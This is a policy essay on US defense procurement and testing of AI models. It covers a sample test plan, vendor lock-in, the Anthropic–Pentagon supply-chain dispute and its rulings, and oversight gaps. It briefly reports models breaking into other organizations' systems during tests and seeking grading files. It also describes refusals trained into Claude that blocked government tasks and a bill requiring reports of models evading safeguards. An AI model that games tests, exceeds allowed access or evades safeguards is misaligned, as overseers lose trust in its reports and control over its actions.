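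A test can also do harm outside the laboratory. Taylor notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into other organizations' systems during testing. OpenAI's models got into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. An agency that tests a model on a classified network therefore has to isolate the test. It should also keep the answer key elsewhere, because some models look for grading files.

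Agencies buying a model have an advantage over safety testers because they can test it on real work. Safety testers usually have to invent situations in which the model could do harm, and these often look artificial. An agency testing a model's summaries can put real reports through its normal work queue, which gives the model few clues that the results will be graded.

### Does Pentagon guidance cover any of this?

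Lugo and Davis of Purdue University examined whether the Pentagon's rules would lead a program office to plan for these problems. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying custom software. The pathway has a planning phase, in which the office writes its strategies for testing, security and support, and an execution phase, in which developers repeatedly build and release the software.

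Lugo and Davis invented two programs to study, because real ones take years and many of their documents are not public. One was for an AI system that would combine imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, often with a poor network connection. The other was for conventional software that would plan fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the planning phase and asked what the written rules required at each point. The comparison helped them separate problems specific to AI from those that affect all military software.

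For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit if it told the office directly what to do, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, or absent.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where training data came from or how well people labeled them |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
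| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Support after delivery | Partial | No standard threshold for retesting or retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review before development starts |

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, an office could usually find relevant advice if it knew where to look. Even the good rating for testing depended on CDAO guidance that the core rules did not fully include. An office that missed this guidance might test the model like ordinary software, checking whether each input produced the expected output. Without a clear trigger for retesting, it might also approve a new model as a routine update.

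One analyst assigned all the ratings, because only one of the two researchers had worked in defense acquisition. Another expert might have drawn the line between "explicit" and "partial" differently. The study also examines documents rather than results, and an office could perform better or worse than its rules require. Lugo and Davis warn that their findings may apply less well to simple office tools such as GenAI.mil.

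The rating for support after delivery may be too generous. It relies partly on the White House memorandum M-25-22, which supports monitoring after purchase, reverting to an earlier version, and setting standards that a new version must meet. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include a system that recommends targets, so the office would have even less guidance.

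Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, with required plans that state what would trigger monitoring, retraining or a return to an earlier version. That seems sensible, but a required section can easily become boilerplate, so the plans would be more useful to an office if they had to contain numbers.

### A test plan for summarizing intelligence reports

In this invented example, an agency wants a model to write a 150-word summary of every incoming report. Analysts will use the summaries to decide which reports to read in full. Junior staff write the summaries now, and the agency must decide whether to switch to the model.

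The agency first defines a summary as seriously wrong if it contradicts the report, invents a fact or omits something an analyst would have needed to act on. A refusal to summarize also counts, since reports about bombings are part of the job. Senior analysts then grade 1,000 old summaries by the junior staff and find 50 seriously wrong, a baseline of 5%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%.

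| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Material | 300 recent reports, drawn at random, that the vendor has never seen |
| Comparison | Junior staff summarize the same 300 reports |
| Grading | Two senior analysts grade each summary without knowing who or what wrote it, and a third settles disagreements |
| Pass mark | At most eight serious errors in the model's 300 summaries |
| Full retest | Any new model version, or any change to its safeguards or instructions |
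| Monthly check | 100 summaries from normal work, with a full retest if six or more contain serious errors |

The pass mark is well below 15 errors, the average for a model with a true error rate of 5%, because such a model could make fewer by chance. It would pass only about 3% of the time, while a model with a 2% rate would pass about 85% of the time. If the agency instead required 300 perfect summaries, the number the earlier formula for failure-free trials gives for a claim of 99% reliability, it would almost always reject the 2% model, although that model is clearly better than the agency's staff.

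The agency can use the junior staff's summaries of the same reports to check the sample. If the staff made five errors instead of about 15, that month's reports were probably unusually easy, and the agency should draw another sample before trusting the model's score. The reports should also come from many sources and concern many events, so that the trials are roughly independent. To find out whether the model's errors are random, the agency can run 50 of the reports through it five times each.

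People have to read these summaries, whereas a computer can sometimes check a model's mathematical proof. If each summary takes ten minutes to grade and two graders each read all 600, they will need 200 hours in total. A retest takes half as long because the junior staff do not have to repeat their part. That is manageable even if the vendor replaces the model three times a year.

The monthly check detects unannounced changes, as well as changes in the reports themselves. If the model's error rate stays at 2%, the check will cause an unnecessary retest about once in five years. If the rate rises to 8%, the check has about an 82% chance of detecting the increase in any given month. If the rate rises only to 5%, the chance is 38% in one month and about 77% over three months.

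Even accurate summaries may not help the analysts. Before switching completely, the agency should give half the analysts the model's summaries and the other half the junior staff's for two weeks, then swap the groups for another two. Analysts will later cite some of that month's reports in finished assessments, a sign that those reports mattered. For each kind of summary, the agency can count how many of the cited reports analysts failed to open at the time and how many hours they spent reading.

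The contract has to make the retest possible. The vendor should give notice before changing the model and keep the old version running until the new one has passed. Otherwise the agency may not discover that the new version makes too many errors until the old one is gone.

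## Dependence on a supplier and the cost of leaving

A contract can require a vendor to keep an old model running while the agency tests a new one. But an agency that cannot manage without the vendor has little power to enforce the contract. A buyer is locked in when changing suppliers would cost so much that it stays with one it would not choose again. Lock-in usually builds up through decisions that were sensible at the time.

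A product becomes harder to replace once an office has stored its files in the product's format and trained its staff to use it, and security officials have spent months approving it for a classified network. It becomes harder still when programmers write software that depends on it and contractors build it into their own products, sometimes without the agency knowing. Replacing a language model also takes work, though it ought to be easier than replacing a database because staff can type the same question into a rival model. Staff will have learned how to word instructions so that one particular model follows them, and the agency's test results will apply only to that model.

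In an invented example, an agency pays $10 million a year for a system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $7 million. Switching would cost a one-time $12 million to convert data, retrain staff, get security approval and rebuild software. If the agency expects to need the system for three more years, switching would save only $9 million, so it stays. The current vendor could charge up to $11 million a year (7 + 12 ÷ 3) before leaving became cheaper. If the agency looked only one year ahead, the vendor could charge up to $19 million.

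### The military's standard computer

The US military set up the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) in the early 1960s to carry warnings and orders between national leaders and commanders. At first it was a loose collection of about 160 computer systems at 81 sites, using about 30 kinds of general-purpose software. In 1971 the Pentagon chose Honeywell to supply a standard machine and initially ordered 35 computers from its 6000 series. With one type of computer, military commands could share programs, training and spare parts.

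The case for a standard was good, but the Pentagon had based its requirements on the computing of the 1960s, when machines mostly processed jobs in batches. Honeywell's computers suited that work, but commanders in a crisis needed to ask questions and exchange data over a network, which engineers had to add later. The operating system also could not reliably separate users with different clearances, so a site generally had to clear everyone who used a machine for the most secret data on it.

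In a 1977 exercise, several major commands tried to work together over an experimental network of these computers, and about 62% of their attempts to use it failed. If the failures were independent, three attempts in a row would have succeeded only about 5% of the time (0.38^3).

GAO concluded in December 1979 that the computer system was unreliable, hard to expand and poor at transferring data. It blamed much of this on the lack of a single office with authority over the whole program. The Pentagon disputed the harsher findings and pointed out that the exercise had tested a prototype network. That is a fair response to the 62% figure, but it doesn't address GAO's complaint that the standard computers made it expensive to adopt newer technology.

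Moving off the Honeywell machines took far longer than buying them. A program to modernize the hardware and software began in the early 1980s. The Pentagon reorganized it at the end of the decade and dropped its successor in 1992. Meanwhile, sites could buy newer Honeywell machines that ran their old programs. This was the easiest choice for each site, but it prolonged the dependence. The eventual replacement, the Global Command and Control System, brought many existing programs together on commercial workstations. The Pentagon switched off the old network in August 1996, almost 17 years after GAO's report. Poor management explains part of the delay, but commanders also needed the old system every day while engineers built the new one.

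### Claude and the two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. The department began using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, in March 2025. A rival without the same approvals could not have replaced Anthropic quickly.

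Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model selects a target and launches a strike by itself. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to accept any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

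On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include the any-lawful-use term. Relations worsened in a separate dispute over an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

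On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential. They make more sense together as the reaction of a buyer that cannot easily switch vendors, for whom a vendor is dangerous partly because it is essential. Being dangerous in this way does not make the vendor a saboteur.

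### The designations and the removal order

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

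Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on two laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September.

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month and that the work on Maven and Palantir's software had moved months earlier. Michael did not say how the 90% was measured. If it was a share of the number of systems, the remaining 10% could include those hardest to move.

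Even so, the Pentagon left Claude much faster than it left WWMCCS. Models take instructions in ordinary language, and several strong rivals were available. The cost of the move and its effect on the quality of the work are not in the public record. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. His account is secondhand, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic. A blind comparison of the models on the same tasks would be better evidence.

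Another official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison reflects the limits of GenAI.mil more than those of the models.

Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and pointed out that the leading model changes often. That gives a buyer reason to keep an alternative ready even if it has no dispute with its vendor.

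### Contractors' products

The Pentagon could decide what ran on its own networks, but contractors had to find out where their products used Claude and whether they could keep it. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defense. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members would have to redesign products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

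Government lawyers later described a narrower ban, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. But these assurances covered only one of the two designations. After an appeals court upheld the other, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports. A contractor may find it easier to stop using the products altogether than to follow a partial ban, even if the law does not require it.

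The government also wanted to keep some of Anthropic's products. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's new Mythos model around April.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because each designation rested on its own law.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
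| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

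Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found the designation arbitrary. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

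The other case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The quarrel over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. He also found that prompt notice and a later chance to respond gave Anthropic due process.

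Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

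The two rulings can both be right about the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and Michael's memo gives some support to each view. He objected both to Anthropic's restrictive terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Both rulings may still change. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order of March,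 but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What each side gets right

The Pentagon's best argument is that relying on Claude is risky even if Anthropic is not hostile. Anthropic trains its own judgments into each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon has to adopt new versions or fall behind. A test of 300 requests would usually miss a refusal that occurs once in 1,000, and one such refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. If the Pentagon had removed Claude only from its direct contracts, the same risk would have remained in contractors' products.

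Anthropic can reply that it stated its limits openly and that the Pentagon accepted them for about two years. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry about retraining applies to OpenAI and Google too. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another vendor. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company's request for a rehearing argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

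The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to stop using Claude for missions that might run into its limits. It is a weaker reason to ban harmless uses by contractors, and no reason for the complete business ban that Hegseth first announced. But Anthropic's openness does not make Claude suitable for a mission that its terms prohibit. Other buyers would also suffer if vendors concluded that admitting a model's weaknesses could get them excluded, because such admissions are already hard to get.

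### Several suppliers and replaceable parts

Keeping several suppliers protects an agency if one fails, raises its price or withdraws, but only if the agency has tested more than one of them. Suppose an agency uses models for 50 tasks, and each task needs a 100-hour retest, like the one described earlier for intelligence summaries, whenever a vendor replaces its model. If each vendor does so three times a year, the agency would spend 15,000 hours a year on retesting for each vendor it keeps.

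| Arrangement | Retests per task each year | Total hours of grading |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 3 | 15,000 |
| One main vendor, and a standby tested once a year | 4 | 20,000 |
| Three vendors, with every version tested | 9 | 45,000 |

Keeping a tested standby adds 5,000 hours of senior analysts' time a year. If that time costs $100 an hour, the testing costs $500,000 a year, plus the second vendor's fees. If losing the main model with no replacement ready would cost the agency $20 million, the extra testing is worthwhile if the annual chance of losing it is above 2.5%. Testing three vendors fully makes sense for a few critical tasks, but probably not for all 50.

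Switching suppliers is easier if the agency's software does not depend on a particular model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the government own the software layer between the models and government users. That layer would send each task to a model, convert the answers to a common format, apply the government's rules and keep the logs. It would also provide a fallback when a model is unavailable. People would still have to approve any consequential action.

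Wei and Shu's design is conceptual, and they ran no experiments to test it. It would probably make models easier to replace, but it can't force a vendor to remove a refusal trained into a model. The government would also have to build and maintain the layer, and might lose features that only one model offers. If a contractor builds the layer and keeps control of it, the agency may come to depend on the contractor instead.

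The Pentagon had good reason to want its commands to work together, but it standardized WWMCCS on computers from one company, Honeywell. A standard for exchanging data would have let the commands replace their machines at different times, though somebody would have needed the authority to enforce it. Buying from several AI vendors without such a standard could bring back the incompatible systems that the Honeywell purchase was meant to end.

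### Holding the weights and planning the exit

An agency that has a copy of a model's weights and the right to keep using them can run the model even if the vendor leaves. But it then needs its own computers and engineers and strong protection against theft, and the vendor may charge much more because the weights are its most valuable asset. Open models avoid that extra charge, but they may be less capable.

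The Anthropic dispute shows that holding a model's weights does little to help the government with future versions. Claude already ran on the Pentagon's systems in a form that Anthropic could not alter or switch off, so the government's remaining worry was the next model. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The weights are therefore useful for only a limited time, perhaps a year or two for a task that changes slowly, and much less where an adversary's technology is improving quickly.

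Exit terms are cheaper, and can require the vendor to give six months' notice, continue the service at the old price and help with the move. The contract should let the agency keep its test results, as well as its data, logs and instructions in a form other systems can read. The vendor may charge for these promises, and both sides should agree on them before the agency depends on the product. By February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about the future terms of a model already in use on classified networks.

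An agency can test its exit plan by moving one office to the standby model for a week each year. The office will probably do less work that week, and the agency may discover that a forgotten program still sends requests to the usual vendor.

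## What auditors, courts and legislators can see

An agency can rehearse leaving a supplier without telling outsiders. Members of Congress, auditors and judges learn about the agency's weaknesses only if somebody tells them or they have the power to ask, and most ask after the agency has signed the contract.

| Overseer | What it can demand | When it usually acts | Can it stop a purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
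| DOT&E | Pentagon records and changes to an operational test plan | Before full-rate production | It can delay a test by rejecting the plan, but the defense secretary can buy despite a bad result |
| Inspectors general | Agency records and, by subpoena, company documents | During or after a program, often following a complaint | No |
| GAO as auditor | Agency records, with exceptions for intelligence | After Congress asks | No |
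| GAO in a bid protest | The agency's record of the competition | Within days of an award | It can usually pause a standard contract for up to 100 days |
| Congressional committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Every year, with the budget | Yes, if the rest of Congress agrees to withhold money or change the law |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | After somebody sues | Yes, if the purchase broke the law |
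| Requesters under the Freedom of Information Act | Existing records that no exemption protects | Usually after signing | No |

The law requires a major weapons program to finish its first full operational test before it goes beyond low-rate production. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can add other programs to the office's oversight list. The 2025 frontier AI agreements began as small prototypes, so they would probably have been on the list only if the director had added them.

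Inspectors general have wide access, but the defense secretary can forbid an audit that touches on intelligence or war plans if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must then be told. The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

An audit's timing matters as much as the auditors' access. The inspector general's audit of the Army's IVAS headset came out while most of the money was still uncommitted, but the Trailblazer audit came two years after NSA awarded the main contract.

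### How a rival stopped a production order

GAO comes closest to vetoing a purchase when it rules on bid protests. In 2018 Oracle protested a cloud computing agreement, originally capped at $950 million, that the Army had awarded to a smaller company, REAN Cloud. The Army had paid REAN for a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement and then ordered production without another competition. GAO upheld the protest because the prototype agreement had not provided for a production order and REAN had not finished the whole prototype. The Pentagon, which had already cut the ceiling to $65 million, dropped the deal.

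The four frontier AI agreements could lead to production orders in the same way, so a rival company might be able to make the same argument. But GAO generally considers only whether an agency was allowed to use an other transaction agreement, not whether it chose the best company. Judges have disagreed about how far they can review these agreements.

Courts can stop a purchase that breaks the law, as Palantir's suit against the Army showed, but they do not decide whether a product works. The two Anthropic rulings, for example, concerned the Pentagon's legal powers and motives. Courts can also act only when someone with a legal interest sues, such as a losing bidder. The soldiers who will use the system generally lack that interest.

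### What Congress learns, and when

Congress can end any program by refusing to fund it, but its committees depend heavily on what agencies report. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major program exceeds its budget, and then to cancel, restructure or recertify the program. The watchdog group POGO says the government has enforced the law poorly. Even if the law were enforced well, Congress would not be notified under it about a fixed-price AI model that stays within its budget but gives wrong answers.

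Committees also use smaller penalties. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. The penalty is mild, but it affects the officials responsible rather than the program's users.

Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. The Intercept obtained the frontier AI contracts this way, more than a year after the first company signed. Records released this late can influence later purchases but not the one they describe.

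Britain has a check that applies before a purchase goes ahead. The top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence answers personally to Parliament for the ministry's spending. If a minister wants a purchase the official considers unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written order to proceed. The order goes to the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. Ministers can still overrule the objection, and there is little public evidence of how the rule has affected secret computing projects.

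### Why Congress created an independent test office

Until the early 1980s, each US military service ran the operational tests of its own new weapons. Its testers were separate from its program offices, but both answered to the same leaders, who often wanted to buy the weapon. Senators from both parties argued that Congress was voting on production without reliable test results. The Pentagon objected that another office would add bureaucracy and delay. In September 1983 Congress created the office, DOT&E, under a civilian director.

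The Army began buying the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, before completing realistic tests. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on it, because the tests had shown that it was only slightly better than existing air defenses. The cancellation suggests that realistic testing can stop a bad program but should happen before production starts.

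### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and a smaller office would help the Pentagon field weapons faster. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is more than $6 million for each eliminated post, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending.

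Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programs. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who saw the halving of the office as a signal that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster, without the testing it had required since the 1980s.

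Hegseth's argument would be convincing if the office had been doing much unnecessary work, but too little of the internal review has been published to tell. The office's main legal duties did not change. With half the staff and the same programs, it has to rely more on tests that the services plan and run, which is close to the arrangement that Congress rejected in 1983.

The cuts came just before the Pentagon signed its frontier AI agreements. When DefenseScoop asked how CDAO had vetted the four companies' models, a defense official replied that the department would assess the risks "as part of" the prototyping and would not say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, thought the official should have said that the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing. He said that in his old job he owed the public an explanation of how the military tested AI, even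 when he had to leave out sensitive details.

Testing during a prototype is reasonable, and Khlaaf accepts that some experiments may not need a full assessment beforehand. But she points out that even an experiment can expose secret data. Congress cannot tell from a general promise to manage risk who will run the tests or what result would end the project.

### What the spending databases leave out

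Agencies report their standard contracts to a federal procurement database, which supplies data to USAspending.gov, the government's main public site for tracking awards. The Pentagon also records other transaction agreements for prototypes in the database, and commercial services such as HigherGov copy the entries. But USAspending.gov has generally left these agreements out, so anyone who relies on it could miss much of this spending.

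Even a complete list of payments may not show which companies do the work. The Pentagon makes many of these agreements through consortia, which are groups of companies with one organization managing the paperwork. If the Army pays a consortium manager $60 million and the manager divides it among 12 companies, the database may show only the manager. A legislator who wants to know how much one AI company received then has to ask the Army.

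The entries also contain little information about results. OpenAI's entry in HigherGov, for example, does not show whether the prototype had met its goals when the Pentagon extended the agreement. Entries for standard contracts have the same gap, but it matters more for prototypes because a successful one can lead straight to a production order.

GAO can fill some of these gaps. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let it examine the company's records. One exception covers some companies that have not recently accepted such audits under another government agreement, and these are often the companies that prototype agreements are meant to attract.

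The Defense Department also publishes no inventory of its AI uses. Other large agencies have to publish one, but the department is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. The department can have good reasons to hide a targeting system, but it has less obvious reason to hide a program that sorts maintenance requests.

### GAO's audit of responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines whether the Pentagon is following its own rules for safe and trustworthy AI. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020. In 2022 it issued a plan with 64 tasks, such as developing tools for testing AI, and divided them among its offices. CDAO leads the effort, while the military services and defense agencies do most of the work.

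The lead office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The posts included one for an AI ethicist, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In April, four years after the plan came out, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished.

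The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a set of generative AI tools. During that time, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out how other parts of the department were handling the same problems. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so nothing requires it to continue.

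GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI system each. NSA was not among them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives some of the answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the department's responsible AI policy | Four respondents said their system had none |
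| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |

The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are a worrying sign, because a model's performance can change after purchase. But ten systems are a small sample of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO did not choose the ten at random and says its results do not represent the whole department. Even with a random sample of ten, the share of respondents who did not know could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The respondents were also describing their own systems, which may have made their answers too favorable.

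The survey ran from June to August 2025, when the Pentagon was just signing its frontier AI agreements and had not yet opened GenAI.mil. GAO updated its descriptions of the ten systems through March 2026, but the survey answers still contain little about how the department oversees the portal's chatbots. Two comments do apply to the chatbots: the Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said vendors' proprietary models were not transparent enough.

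GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address its staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email but set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. As of September 2025, the department had sent GAO no update on that recommendation since an August 2024 plan in which it said the work needed more money.

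A charter would be easy to write, but the staffing problem is harder to fix because it reflects a change in policy. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and redefines responsible AI to mean using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An office can meet that definition by changing a contract, without testing whether the model works.

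### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Two senators have proposed getting more information directly from the companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet certain other conditions.

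| Requirement | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Describe their security measures, who has access to model weights and training, and any theft, sabotage or suspected serious incident |
| Model behavior | Report cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted on its own unprompted or behaved in other "concerning" ways |
| Certification | Confirm at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete |
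| 72-hour limit | Report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it |
| Seven-day limit | Report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of discovering that it is material |

Banks is mainly concerned about spies and insiders, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The requirement on model behavior would also help buyers, because a company usually sees a model's failures long before its customers do. Renewing the certification every 90 days suits products that vendors replace several times a year.

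The threshold would cover the 2025 agreements if it counts their ceilings, but not if it counts only the money first committed. A small company whose model runs inside another contractor's product might not be covered at all.

The seven-day limit also leaves the company a lot of discretion, because it starts only when the company decides that a problem is material. If engineers noticed a model evading a safeguard on March 1 and the company decided on April 15 that this was material, it could wait until April 22, 52 days after the discovery, to tell the Pentagon. A better rule would require a short preliminary notice soon after engineers first notice a problem, even if the company had not yet judged its seriousness.

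There is no public sign that either chamber had voted on the bill by early December 2026. Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, that bill has the same two deadlines but would also ban most autonomous lethal weapons and require strict testing of high-risk military AI. The narrower bill leaves out the ban, which probably makes it easier for Republicans to support.

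### AI in the defense authorization acts

Proposals like these often become law as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 directed the Pentagon to set up a team, led by CDAO, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Legis1 notes that it also calls for a review of whether the department has enough computing power for AI, and for NSA guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The assessment team is the most relevant to buyers, but leading it adds work for CDAO, which could not fill its existing posts.

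The fiscal 2027 act has been harder to pass. The House approved its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the two versions.

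The defense bill may yet include some of the AI reporting rules. Banks said on Fox that a requirement for AI contractors to report insider threats was part of the bill. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June called for voluntary guidance on the same threats. Companies would accept guidance more easily, but the Pentagon would not learn from it about an incident that a company preferred to keep quiet.

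Congress is considering separate rules for the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill it sent to the full Senate in May, would require reports on novel uses of AI and a review of how these agencies use AI to support targeting. Such reports may be the only outside check on some secret systems, and they depend on the agencies to describe their own failures accurately.

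### Does oversight slow adoption?

Officials who want less oversight have a serious argument. An adversary may adopt a useful system while an American agency is still answering auditors, and some companies would rather not bid than do the paperwork. These losses are hard to count because auditors don't review products that companies never offered. Palantir's lawsuit shows that a legal check can cause real delay, although the dispute began with the Army's own decision to rule out commercial products.

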